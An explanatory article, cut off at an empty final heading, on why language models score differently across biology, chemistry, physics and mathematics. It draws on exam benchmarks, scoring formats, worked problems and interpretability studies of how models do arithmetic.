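# Why language models score differently in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics

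## How language models are tested by subject

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers compare them with exam questions, often from school and university subjects. For several years, models scored higher in biology and the factual parts of chemistry than in physics and mathematics. The usual explanation was that they recalled facts well but made mistakes in long calculations. Since late 2024, a newer kind of model has closed the gap on many tests and reversed it on some, though other recent tests still show the earlier pattern.

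A *subject score* is the share of questions a model answers correctly, or of marks it earns, in one academic subject on one test. A model's *subject profile* is its set of subject scores, compared with one another. Both depend on the test as well as the model.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one (usually with some randomness), adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers its developers adjust while training it on a very large body of text. *Recall* means producing a fact or a standard explanation stored in those weights, without looking it up.

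*Multi-step reasoning* means reaching an answer through a chain of symbolic or numerical steps, each of which depends on earlier ones. Language models do this badly if they have to answer at once, because they do only a limited amount of computation for each token. It helps if the model first writes out the intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, because it can then use what it has written to compute the next step. Users of earlier models often had to ask for this in the prompt, and it didn't guarantee a correct answer. In a physical chemistry problem from *SCIBENCH* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the older model GPT-4 wrote down the correct radiation formula but got the arithmetic wrong, giving an answer about twice the true value.

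A *reasoning model* is a language model trained, mainly by reinforcement learning, to produce long chains of thought before answering. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded ones. This training improves scores, but unevenly. *PhysElite* (2026), a test of olympiad-level physics, compared six reasoning models with twelve standard ones. Reasoning models took four of the top six places, but a strong standard model could match or beat the middling reasoning models.

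### Three questions worked in full

The first two questions below come from topics in England's official *GCE AS and A level subject content* (2014), which sets out what pupils study for the exams they take at about 18.

A biology question might ask where in the cell glycolysis takes place. Glycolysis, the first stage of respiration, splits glucose in the cytoplasm, and the later stages take place in the mitochondria. To answer, a model only needs to recall that glycolysis happens in the cytoplasm, which it has almost certainly learned because thousands of textbooks and revision pages repeat it.

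A chemistry question might ask what happens when you add sodium hydroxide solution to copper(II) sulfate solution. The answer is that a pale blue solid, copper(II) hydroxide, forms. This is *descriptive chemistry*, which covers the properties, reactions and uses of substances rather than calculation or working out structures. A pupil might also have to write the equation, Cu²⁺ + 2OH⁻ → Cu(OH)₂, which takes some balancing of charges, but they have to remember the colour of the solid.

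*A skier heads down a 10° slope. The coefficient of friction between ski and snow is 0.1. Ignoring air resistance, what is the skier's acceleration?* This physics problem, from a textbook published by OpenStax, takes several steps to solve.

The solver first has to choose the laws: Newton's second law, F = ma, and the friction law, which makes the friction force equal to the coefficient μ times the normal force N (the force with which the slope pushes back on the skier). Next comes the geometry. Gravity pulls the skier down the slope with a force mg sin θ and into the slope with a force mg cos θ. The skier does not sink into the snow or rise from it, so N = mg cos θ, and friction is μmg cos θ, directed up the slope. Newton's law along the slope then gives

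mg sin θ − μmg cos θ = ma

The mass cancels, which leaves

a = g(sin θ − μ cos θ) = 9.80 × (0.1736 − 0.1 × 0.9848) = 9.80 × 0.0751 ≈ 0.74 m/s²

That agrees with the answer on College Physics Answers, a website of worked solutions. Each line of the calculation uses the one before, so if the model gives friction the wrong sign, it will get 2.7 m/s² even if its arithmetic is correct.

A model can make a subtler mistake by taking the normal force from the wrong example. In UCF Pressbooks' *Further Applications of Newton's Laws*, a 100 kg crate stands on a level floor and the normal force equals its full weight, 980 N. A model that assumes the same on the slope gets 0.72 m/s². The reasoning is wrong, but a marking scheme that accepts anything within 5% of the right number would accept this answer.

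### Recall and calculation within one subject

Exam syllabuses in biology and physics both require recall and reasoning, although these examples may suggest that biology is recall and physics is reasoning. A biology question might ask for the probability that exactly one of three children has a recessive disease when both parents carry one copy of the gene. Each child has a 1 in 4 chance of the disease, so the answer is 3 × ¼ × ¾ × ¾ = 27/64, or about 42%, which takes a small calculation in several steps. A physics question might ask for the definition of electric current, which a student can answer from memory as the rate of flow of charge.

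Under the A-level rules, mathematical skills must account for at least 10% of the assessment in biology, 20% in chemistry and 40% in physics. But *GCSE, AS and A level Assessment Objectives* divides the marks in the same way for all three subjects: 30–35% for knowledge and understanding, 40–45% for applying them, and 25–30% for analysis and evaluation. A biology paper that follows this scheme must therefore test more than recall of facts.

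*STEMVerse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) pooled about 20,000 questions from older tests and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label each one by the kind of thinking it requires. Qwen3-14B-Instruct, a small open model, scored 41.6% on biology questions labelled "remember", 31.7% on those labelled "apply" and 61.4% on those labelled "analyze", so the labels do not consistently rank questions from easy to hard. The model scored 52.9% on physics questions labelled "remember", but the comparison with biology is unreliable because the physics questions came partly from different tests, including one of everyday physical common sense.

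Some questions can't be clearly sorted into tests of recall and tests of applying knowledge. One chemistry problem in the collection is to find how many ways a C₆₀ molecule can vibrate. The rule for a molecule of this type with N atoms is 3N − 6, which gives 174. A small Llama model had the right number of atoms, but only multiplied it by three and answered 180. Li and colleagues treat this as a failure to apply knowledge, but it could equally be a failure to recall the "− 6".

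The best-known test with a separate score for each subject is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including college biology, conceptual physics and formal logic. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) used the answers of 1,000 open models to estimate the difficulty of each of MMLU's 14,042 questions. Subject accounted for only about 14% of the variation in difficulty, so most of the variation was among questions in the same subject. They also warn that the official division into STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and non-STEM subjects is a rough guide to the skills a question requires, because college biology, a STEM subject, needs a good deal of recall, while formal logic, which is classed as non-STEM, needs chains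 of inference.

An experiment with hints supports the same conclusion. In *Meta-Cognitive Analysis* (2024), factual and procedural hints helped almost equally on MMLU's STEM questions, scoring 0.80 and 0.72 respectively on the paper's scale. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, procedural hints helped more than twice as much as factual ones.

### Question formats and chance levels

MMLU is a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so blind guessing earns 25% on average. Hendrycks and colleagues ended each prompt with "Answer:" and took whichever letter from A to D the model gave the highest probability. A model tested this way cannot write a chain of thought before answering, which makes the skier problem much harder but doesn't affect the glycolysis question. Later testers often let the model write first and took the letter from the end of its response.

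Guessing raises scores on multiple-choice tests. If a model can answer a share *s* of the questions without guessing and guesses at random among four options on the rest, its expected score is *s* + (1 − *s*)/4. An expected score of 40% therefore means that the model can answer only 20% of the questions without guessing. So a score of 40% on a multiple-choice biology test and 20% on a physics test without options may reflect the same command of each subject.

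Guessing gets a true/false statement right half the time. *ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an item from the 2023 International Biology Olympiad in which candidates judge five statements about an experiment on algae. Six leading models averaged 2.83 out of 5. If each statement earns one point, guessing would earn 2.5 on average. If the item counted only when all five judgements were right, guessing would succeed once in 32 tries on average.

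In a short-answer test the model supplies a number, a word or an expression, so its chance of guessing correctly falls almost to zero. Wang and colleagues chose free-response problems with a single numerical answer for this reason. The weakness of the format is that working earns no credit, so a model that sets up the skier problem correctly but gets the last multiplication wrong scores the same as one that writes nonsense.

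In marked free-response tests, an examiner, human or automatic, compares the whole solution, including the working, with a marking scheme and awards partial credit. These tests have no fixed chance level, though a vague answer with the right vocabulary may earn a mark or two under a loose scheme. Partial credit can raise scores considerably. In *PhysElite*, every model's average score for steps was higher than its share of correct final answers. The format may also differ between subjects in a single benchmark (a standard set of test questions). Zhao and colleagues use a language model to mark open-ended physics and chemistry solutions against official schemes, but score the biology olympiad from a fixed answer key, so their biology and physics percentages are not fully comparable.

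### Repeated attempts: mean@k and pass@k

A model picks tokens with some randomness, so its score can change from one run to the next. When Zhao and colleagues repeatedly gave Claude Opus 4.7 the 2026 International Chemistry Olympiad and marked each attempt separately, its total scores varied by nearly 5 points out of 60. A difference that large can reverse the ranking of two subjects with close scores.

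Testers therefore often run each question several times and report one of two figures. *Mean@k* is the average accuracy over *k* attempts. *Pass@k* is the share of questions that the model solves in at least one of *k* attempts. Take an invented model that tries two biology questions and two physics questions four times each:

| Subject | Correct attempts, first question | Correct attempts, second question | mean@4 | pass@2 | pass@4 |
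|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Physics | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 83% | 100% |

Biology and physics have the same mean@4 score, but physics has a much higher pass@4 score. This is because the model sometimes solves each of the two physics questions, while it always solves one biology question and never solves the other.

The pass@2 column needs a formula, which Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give for the general case. If a model makes *n* attempts at a question and *c* of them are correct, then

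pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The fraction is the chance that all *k* chosen attempts are wrong. For either physics question there are six ways to choose two attempts out of four, and only one of the six contains both failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. The tester averages the result over all questions. With *k* = 1 the formula reduces to *c*/*n*, so pass@1, or single-attempt accuracy, is the plain average over all *n* attempts.

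Pass@k can be much higher than mean@k. The programming model that Chen and colleagues tested solved 28.8% of its problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred. Pass@k is useful only when someone can tell which attempt is right, as a programmer can by running the code. Mean@k is the relevant figure for a pupil who asks a chatbot once and can't tell whether the answer is right. Pass@k means little on multiple-choice tests, since blind guessing among four options gives a pass@4 of 68%.

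### The claim and three explanations

The claim is that, on questions of comparable level, language models score higher in biology and descriptive chemistry than in physics and mathematics because they recall facts and standard explanations well but fail at multi-step reasoning. Even if the scores follow this order, the cause could be different.

In early results on MMLU, nine of the ten subjects in which GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, did worst were STEM subjects heavy in mathematics or calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues speculated that the model picked up factual knowledge more readily than procedures. For instance, it could state the order of arithmetic operations and still complete (1 + 1) × 2 with 3. But GPT-3 also scored very low in law and moral judgement, which involve no calculation.

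*BLUEX v2* (2026) tested 21 models on open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. Out of 10, they averaged 8.22 in biology, 7.70 in chemistry, 7.42 in physics and 7.29 in mathematics. The paper attributes the lower scores to the difficulty of symbolic reasoning and equation solving. But in *LiveK12Bench* (2026), a test built on school examinations, every model did worse in chemistry and biology. On the Russian problems in *DOoM* (2025), all the models did better in mathematics than in physics. The paper suggests as one reason that the internet has more well-structured training text for formal mathematics.

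There are three rival explanations for these differences. The first is that multi-step reasoning is difficult because one error spoils everything after it, so models score lowest in the subjects with the longest chains of steps. The second is that scores depend on how models are trained, so models do best in the subjects for which developers have plenty of good text and problems whose answers a computer can check. The third is that the gaps come from flaws in the tests, which include *contamination* (test questions or their answers in the training data), correct responses marked wrong, and defective questions. For example, a problem on LibreTexts' *Friction (Part 2)* describes a 62 kg skier descending a 25° slope at constant speed against 45 N of friction, but constant speed would require about 257 N.

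## Exam results that put biology ahead of physics and mathematics

The view that language models are good at biology and bad at physics comes from tests run between 2020 and 2024. Newer models have since replaced every model in this section, and reasoning models in particular score much higher in physics and mathematics. However, the usual explanation of the gap comes from these older results.

### MMLU

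Students working with Hendrycks and colleagues gathered MMLU's 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice papers for American exams. The largest version of GPT-3 answered 43.9% of the test questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. It scored 50.4% in the social sciences and 36.7% in STEM. Its best subject was US foreign policy, at 69%, and its worst was college chemistry, at 26%.

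*LLaMA* (2023), the paper in which Meta introduced its own family of models, reports that GPT-3 scored 48% in biology, 33% in chemistry and 28% in both physics and mathematics at high school level. Corrected for guessing, these scores mean that GPT-3 could answer about 31% of the biology questions, 11% of the chemistry questions and 4% of the physics and mathematics questions.

Gopher and Chinchilla, two later models from the British company DeepMind, scored 71% and 80% in biology but only 34% and 36% in physics and 24% and 32% in mathematics. As models improved, biology's lead over physics grew from 20 points with GPT-3 to 44 with Chinchilla.

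The physics questions do not seem to have been much harder for people. A table in DeepMind's paper on Gopher, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), lists human expert scores of 95% in high school biology and 90% in both chemistry and physics, though such figures are partly guesswork. In the same table, the best model with extra training on question answering is an exception to the usual order, with 41% in physics and 36% in chemistry.

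Hendrycks and colleagues attributed GPT-3's low scores in calculation-heavy subjects only partly to its weakness in procedures. GPT-3 also made confident mistakes in recall. Asked how many chromosomes a human body cell contains, it chose 23, the number of pairs, with 97.5% confidence. MMLU gave models no room to write out their working, so GPT-3's low scores could have come from not knowing the procedures or from having no space to carry them out.

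### GPT-4 on American exams

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives scores for GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on a range of exams written for people. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 wrote an explanation before choosing a letter. OpenAI scored each exam with and without the questions it had found in the training data, and reported the lower score.

The exams included Advanced Placement (AP) papers, which American pupils take after college-level courses at school. Each paper combines multiple-choice and written questions and is graded from 1 to 5. GPT-4 earned a 5 in biology and a 4 in chemistry, Calculus BC and Physics 2, a course that uses algebra but not calculus. GPT-3.5 earned a 4 in biology, a 3 in physics, a 2 in chemistry and a 1 in calculus.

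The multiple-choice sections, which have about 40 to 60 questions each, show clearer differences between GPT-4's subjects. It scored 96.7% in biology, 71.7% in chemistry, 71.1% in physics and 57.8% in calculus. OpenAI also reported scores for the model before its last stage of training, which uses human ratings to adjust its answers. That version scored 98.3% in biology, 66.7% in calculus, 62.2% in physics and 58.3% in chemistry. Biology was far ahead both times, but the order of the other three subjects reversed.

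The percentiles are harder to compare, because different students take different exams. A grade of 4 put GPT-4 at or above the 71st percentile in chemistry but only the 43rd in calculus, where about 40% of students earn a 5.

Competition results have the same problem. GPT-4 earned similar marks in biology and chemistry, with 87 out of 150 (58%) in the semifinal of the USA Biology Olympiad and 36 out of 60 (60%) in the first round of the American chemistry olympiad. The biology score put it in the 99th percentile, which looks far better than its other competition results, but OpenAI gave no percentile for chemistry. The biology exam may have been harder.

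GPT-4's results were most uneven in mathematics. On the AMC 10, a competition for pupils up to about 16, it scored 30 out of 150, the expected score from guessing on all 25 questions. On the AMC 12, for older pupils, it scored 60. Yet it earned a 5 in AP Statistics. It also scored 700 out of 800 in the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college admission test, slightly below its 710 in reading and writing.

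OpenAI did not explain the differences between subjects. *Brain in a Vat* (2023), a paper on what language models still lack, argues that GPT-4 did well in history, geography and biology because memorising by repetition works in those subjects, and worse in mathematics, physics and chemistry because they require reasoning. The paper cites a Vietnamese school-leaving exam as further support, but the models had large gaps there in biology as well as in mathematics, physics and chemistry. That result fits a divide between the sciences and the humanities better than one between biology and physics.

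### The Chinese university entrance exam

*Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models on GAOKAO Benchmark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used 2,811 questions set between 2010 and 2022 for the gaokao, China's university entrance exam. Of these, 1,781 had fixed answers that a program could check. The other 1,030 required written answers, and two teachers marked each answer. The models tested on both types of question were GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4 and two versions of ERNIE-Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu.

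On the fixed-answer questions, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 80.7% in biology, 55.5% in physics, 53.7% in the mathematics paper for science students and 44.4% in chemistry. On the written questions, it scored 85.6% in biology, 56.7% in physics, 35.0% in chemistry and 24.1% in mathematics. The chemistry figure is based on only nine questions.

Zhang and colleagues write that GPT-4 scored above 70% in biology but below 40% in mathematics and physics. Their tables support this for biology and written mathematics, but not for physics, where both versions scored between 47% and 57%. Chemistry was the weakest science on both kinds of question.

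The mathematics score was less than half as high on written questions as on fixed-answer questions, while the biology score was slightly higher. Zhang and colleagues suggest that written mathematics needs the right formulas and more steps of calculation and reasoning. They propose that scores differ between subjects in general because of the skills each subject tests and the model's training, including how much good text it had on the subject.

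ERNIE-Bot's results give some support to the second cause. Its better version scored 66.1% on the fixed-answer chemistry questions, compared with GPT-4's 44.4%, but only 35.9% in physics. If chemistry were simply hard for language models, ERNIE-Bot would not have done so much better at it than GPT-4, which is the stronger model overall.

The question format also differed between subjects, with one correct option in biology and chemistry but sometimes several in physics. LLaMA-7B, a small open model, scored about 23% in biology and chemistry, which is close to chance, and 0% in physics. GPT-4 scored higher in physics than in chemistry despite the difference in format.

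*AGIEval* (2023), a collection of 8,062 exam questions, does report a physics score below 40%. It includes a different selection of gaokao questions, with about 200 in each science. When it answered directly, GPT-4 scored 75.7% in biology, 51.7% in chemistry, 47.0% in multiple-choice mathematics and 39.0% in physics. Human candidates averaged an estimated 68%, 66%, 73% and 71%, in the same order, so they did not find physics harder than biology.

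*AGIEval* also includes results for GPT-4 with a chain of thought. With a few example questions in the prompt, writing out the steps raised its physics score from 43.5% to 54.5% and lowered its biology score from 80.0% to 72.9%, which halved the gap. In SAT mathematics, without example questions, the chain of thought raised its score from 64.6% to 95.0%. But it didn't help on gaokao mathematics questions without answer options, where GPT-4 scored about 16% either way.

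### College textbook problems

*SCIBENCH* shows that models can score very differently in physics and mathematics, which the usual explanation groups together. It has no biology problems, so it can't show whether models score higher in biology. Wang and colleagues took its 869 problems from ten college textbooks and tested seven models on those that need no picture. They accepted answers within 5% of the correct number.

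GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, solved 42.4% of the problems when it wrote a chain of thought without seeing examples. When the textbooks are pooled by subject, it solved about 54% in mathematics, 45% in chemistry and 29% in physics. Its scores also varied widely within subjects. It solved 61% of the problems from one physical chemistry textbook and 29% from another by the same lead author. In mathematics, it solved 64% in probability and statistics and 38% in differential equations.

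To find out why models failed, Wang and colleagues had two students mark the errors in 112 of GPT-3.5's solutions, and used the results to list ten skills. They then had GPT-3.5 classify each wrong answer under one missing skill, and human checkers discarded about a fifth of these classifications. Poor calculation accounted for 29.0% of the errors when the model answered directly, and 13.6% when it wrote a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, other faults, such as misjudging cause and effect or breaking the problem up badly, made up a larger share of the errors.

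When GPT-4 saw examples and wrote short Python programs to do the arithmetic, its score rose from 30.4% to 43.2%, the highest in the study. The same change lowered GPT-4-Turbo's score from 39.5% to 28.5%. Arithmetic was therefore part of GPT-4's difficulty, but it still got more than half of the problems wrong when Python did the arithmetic.

### Entrance exams in Spanish

Models may have seen many of these exam questions during training. *Bilingual Evaluation of Language Models on General Knowledge in University Entrance Exams* (Sánchez Salido, Morante and colleagues, 2024) uses a dataset meant to avoid this. The dataset, UNED-ACCESS 2024, has 1,003 multiple-choice questions from an entrance course for adults at UNED, Spain's national distance-learning university, which does not usually publish the answers. Twelve models answered the questions in the original Spanish and in an English translation.

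Because some questions had three options and others four, the scores use Cohen's kappa, which here is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect score. Claude 3 Opus, the best model overall, scored 0.95 in biology and 1.00 in biochemistry on the English version. It scored 0.63 in mathematics and 0.44 in advanced mathematics, though the advanced exam had only 24 questions. There was no physics or general chemistry exam.

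For comparison, Sánchez Salido and colleagues gave the same models 2,822 questions from MMLU. In the high school subjects, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.94 in biology, 0.72 in chemistry, 0.62 in physics and 0.33 in mathematics. The subjects came in the same order for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4-Turbo. These three are the strongest models in any of these studies, and their scores show the pattern most clearly.

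Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that models do worse in subjects that need reasoning and calculation than in those that mainly need memory. They also argue convincingly that mathematical notation was not the obstacle, because the biochemistry questions contained formulas in the same notation. But they told the models to give only the letter of the answer. GPT-4 gained 30 points in SAT mathematics when it wrote out its steps, which suggests that this instruction lowered the mathematics scores much more than the biology scores. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the models could reason if they were allowed to write out their steps.

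The clearest exception comes from *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models for Spanish Language* (Miranda, Pichardo-Lagunas and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard on three sample admission exams for Mexico's National Polytechnic Institute. Together, the exams had 374 usable four-option questions. The researchers typed them into the chatbots' websites and reworded any question the model did not answer.

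GPT-3.5 did better in physics than in biology on two of the three exams, by 73% to 59% and by 75% to 60%. On the third, it did better in biology, by 88% to 71%. Across all three, it answered 26 of 36 physics questions and 23 of 35 biology questions correctly. On the same questions, Bard got 20 right in physics and 28 in biology, so it followed the usual order. With so few questions, GPT-3.5's lead in physics could be chance, but two models can clearly differ in how their scores vary by subject on the same exams. Both models scored lower in mathematics than in the other three subjects.

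Miranda and colleagues found that the models did well on familiar problems they could solve with a known formula, and badly on word problems they first had to interpret. This might explain GPT-3.5's physics scores, if most of the physics questions were of the familiar kind. It also suggests that "calculation" is too broad a label for the models' weakness.

### The scores together, and the place of chemistry

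The table gives percentages, except in the two rows marked "kappa". The Mexican figures combine the three exams, and the textbook figures combine the books in each subject.

| Test | Model | Biology | Chemistry | Physics | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, high school (*LLaMA*) | GPT-3 | 48 | 33 | 28 | 28 |
| MMLU, high school (*LLaMA*) | Chinchilla | 80 | 58 | 36 | 32 |
| AP, multiple choice (OpenAI) | GPT-4 | 97 | 72 | 71 | 58 (calculus) |
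| Gaokao, fixed answers (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-4 | 81 | 44 | 56 | 54 |
| Gaokao, written answers (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-4 | 86 | 35 | 57 | 24 |
| Gaokao, direct answers (*AGIEval*) | GPT-4 | 76 | 52 | 39 | 47 |
| College textbooks (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo | – | 45 | 29 | 54 |
| UNED-ACCESS, kappa (Sánchez Salido and colleagues) | Claude 3 Opus | 0.95 | 1.00 (biochemistry) | – | 0.63 |
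| MMLU, high school, kappa (Sánchez Salido and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Mexican admission exams (Miranda and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 | 66 | 59 | 72 | 56 |
| Mexican admission exams (Miranda and colleagues) | Bard | 80 | 62 | 56 | 46 |

Models score higher in biology than in mathematics in every row that has both, and higher in biology than in physics in every row but one. The order of physics and mathematics is much less consistent, and chemistry's position varies the most. Chemistry comes between biology and physics on MMLU, level with physics on the AP papers, and below physics in one selection of gaokao questions but above it in the other.

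None of these studies reports separate scores for descriptive and quantitative chemistry. The closest to a descriptive paper is UNED's biochemistry exam, which Sánchez Salido and colleagues describe as mainly a test of memory, and on which the best models made no mistakes. The chemistry problems that Wang and colleagues chose are all calculations in physical or quantum chemistry, and GPT-4-Turbo failed more than half of them. The contrast fits the claim that models do well in descriptive chemistry, but the only direct evidence for that claim is the 59 biochemistry questions, and an entrance exam with three options per question is much easier than college textbook problems that offer no options.

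## The view that recall is easier for language models than multi-step reasoning

The usual explanation of biology's lead starts with how models learn facts. Each time a common fact, such as where glycolysis takes place, appears in the training data, the model becomes a little more likely to give the right answer. A question about that fact then requires one act of recall and no calculation.

If an examiner changes the slope in the skier problem from 10° to 13°, the model probably has no stored answer, so it has to work through the whole derivation. It may fail at any step, even if it can state the laws of motion and friction perfectly.

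This view requires only that models occasionally make mistakes at each step, and that physics and mathematics questions have more steps than biology questions. It is compatible with models being able to reason. Hendrycks and colleagues offered a similar guess about GPT-3.

### How errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step of a solution right with probability *p*. Suppose also that steps fail independently of one another, and that a single wrong step ruins the final answer. The chance of solving a problem with *n* steps is then

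P(correct) = pⁿ

If a model gets each step right with probability *p* = 0.98, it solves about 82% of ten-step problems and 55% of thirty-step problems. If it also recalls facts correctly 98% of the time, it will score about 43 percentage points higher on one-step recall questions than on thirty-step derivations, even though it is equally reliable at each step.

| Success rate per step | 1 step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
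|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 0.98 | 98% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

The main reply is that models can check their work, so a mistake need not ruin the answer. If the model with *p* = 0.98 finds and repairs 95% of its mistakes, an uncorrected mistake remains in only 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 of steps. The effective success rate per step is then 0.999, and the model solves 97% of thirty-step problems. The gap between recall and derivation shrinks from 43 points to about 3, if recall also succeeds 99.9% of the time.

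Being able to check answers may even give models an advantage in mathematics. Substituting a solution back into an equation exposes most mistakes in the algebra, and comparing units exposes many mistakes in physics. No similar check exists for a model that has learned the wrong location for glycolysis.

Failures can also cluster in particular problems. If a model makes no mistakes on half of its problems, because the method is familiar, and has a success rate of 0.96 per step on the other half, its average per step is still 0.98, but it solves 65% of thirty-step problems instead of 55%. A tester who knows only the average and applies the formula to it will therefore get too low an estimate.

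The argument also assumes that recall is at least as reliable as a step of reasoning. That is plausible for facts about glycolysis, but much less so for a fact that appears on only a few pages of the training data.

### Where models learn facts and procedures

If recall and reasoning work differently, they should depend on different parts of the training text. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues tested this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), using two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The mathematical questions asked the model to find the slope of a line, solve a linear equation or do two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7.

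The direct way to measure a document's influence on a model's answer is to remove the document, train the model again and see how much the probability of the answer changes. Doing this for millions of documents would take too much computation, so Ruis and colleagues used an approximation called an influence function. For each question, they ranked 5 million documents from the training text by their estimated influence on the model's response.

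The researchers then looked for the answer in the 500 most influential documents. For the smaller model, they found it for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The numbers the models needed were often in the collection. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they searched part of the collection and found the result of an intermediate step in a document outside the top 500.

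The most influential documents for the mathematical questions often showed how to solve them. The 100 most influential documents included text or computer code for calculating a slope for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others. This was mostly not true of the factual questions.

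These results support a difference between recall and reasoning, but they don't show that reasoning is harder, because Ruis and colleagues chose types of mathematical problem that each model solved at least 80% of the time and factual questions, half of which it got wrong. They even suggest an advantage for reasoning, since a model that has learned how to calculate a slope can do it with any numbers, while it has to learn each fact separately. The answer to a factual question often appeared several times among the top documents, and Ruis and colleagues suggest that models may need to see a fact repeatedly to memorise it.

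The study has two main weaknesses. It covered only a sample of the training text, so the models could have relied on rare documents outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the documents they found were so relevant. The problems given to the models were also far simpler than those in a physics exam.

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) gives some further evidence that models can learn procedures separately from facts. In that study, models trained first on structured data with no real-world content, and then on ordinary language, code or mathematics. The first stage made the later training more effective.

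### How models do arithmetic internally

Arithmetic is the simplest setting for studying why a reasoning step fails. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four open models as they completed short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". To find which parts of the models affected the answers, they replaced internal values with values from a different problem and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed.

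In Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce the right answers to arithmetic problems. A neuron here is a single number in the model's internal calculation. Most of these neurons followed a simple rule. For example, one became active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of numbers in that range. When the correct answer is 158, several such rules apply, and together they make 158 the most probable answer.

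Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", which is neither the column method that children learn at school nor a stored list of answers. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums it covers fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%. Llama gave wrong answers because the rules that applied did too little to raise the probability of the right number, not because it lacked rules.

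A mechanism like this would be right most of the time but not always, as the error argument assumes. But Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that read numbers one digit at a time may work differently.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one part of the calculation estimates the sum while another works out its last digit, and together they give 95. But if a user asks how it got the answer, the model describes the school method of carrying the 1. A marker therefore can't assume that a model's written working shows how it calculated each number.

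More recent work suggests that language models do arithmetic with a more general process than a loose collection of rules. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a group of neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that adds numbers in several kinds of question. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result to February. It represents each number by its remainders after division by numbers such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, and adds these remainders in parallel.

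Goodfire's researchers could change the month in Llama's answer by changing the output of this group of neurons. But they had to make the signals many times stronger than normal, and they describe their account as incomplete. The two accounts of Llama may also overlap, since Nikankin and colleagues had already argued that number representations of this kind are one part of a larger set of rules.

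In all these experiments, the model had to answer without writing out any working. The results help to explain errors in mental arithmetic, but a model that can write out a long multiplication can break it into much easier sums, or use a calculator if one is available.

Anthropic also traced how Claude names the capital of the state where Dallas is located, which requires two steps but no arithmetic. Claude first retrieved the fact that Dallas is in Texas, then that the capital of Texas is Austin. When the researchers replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento. Biology questions often link facts in this way, so they can also require several correct steps.

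### Where writing out the steps helps

If long calculations lower models' scores, a chain of thought should help most in subjects that require them. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, partly by collecting 1,218 comparisons between chains of thought and direct answers from 110 papers. Chains of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points in symbol manipulation, 12.3 in mathematics (which included physics questions) and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

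They then tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions. The gains reached 66.9 points on the word problems of GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems. Scores on most questions about common sense or reading comprehension improved little or not at all.

On MMLU, up to 95% of the improvement came from questions with an equals sign in their text or in the model's response. This is a rough way to identify calculation, but it ignores the official subjects, so a genetics problem with an equation counts as calculation while a physics definition doesn't.

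Sprague and colleagues also tried to separate planning a solution from carrying it out. They had each model write a short Python program as a plan for solving a word problem. The model then either answered immediately or worked through the program step by step. In a third version, a computer ran the program. For many models and tests, having a plan accounted for less than half of the improvement over direct answers. Working through the steps contributed more, and running the program usually gave the best scores.

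This is good evidence that models from 2024 made many of their mistakes while carrying out steps, at least on word problems. Solutions to physics problems may be harder to plan, because the solver has to choose which laws apply as well as translate the wording into equations.

The results also suggest that part of the gap on early tests such as MMLU came from making models answer with a single letter. Sprague and colleagues prompted models to write out their steps, and called for models with more training in doing so, which reasoning models have received.

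### Recall and derivation within physics

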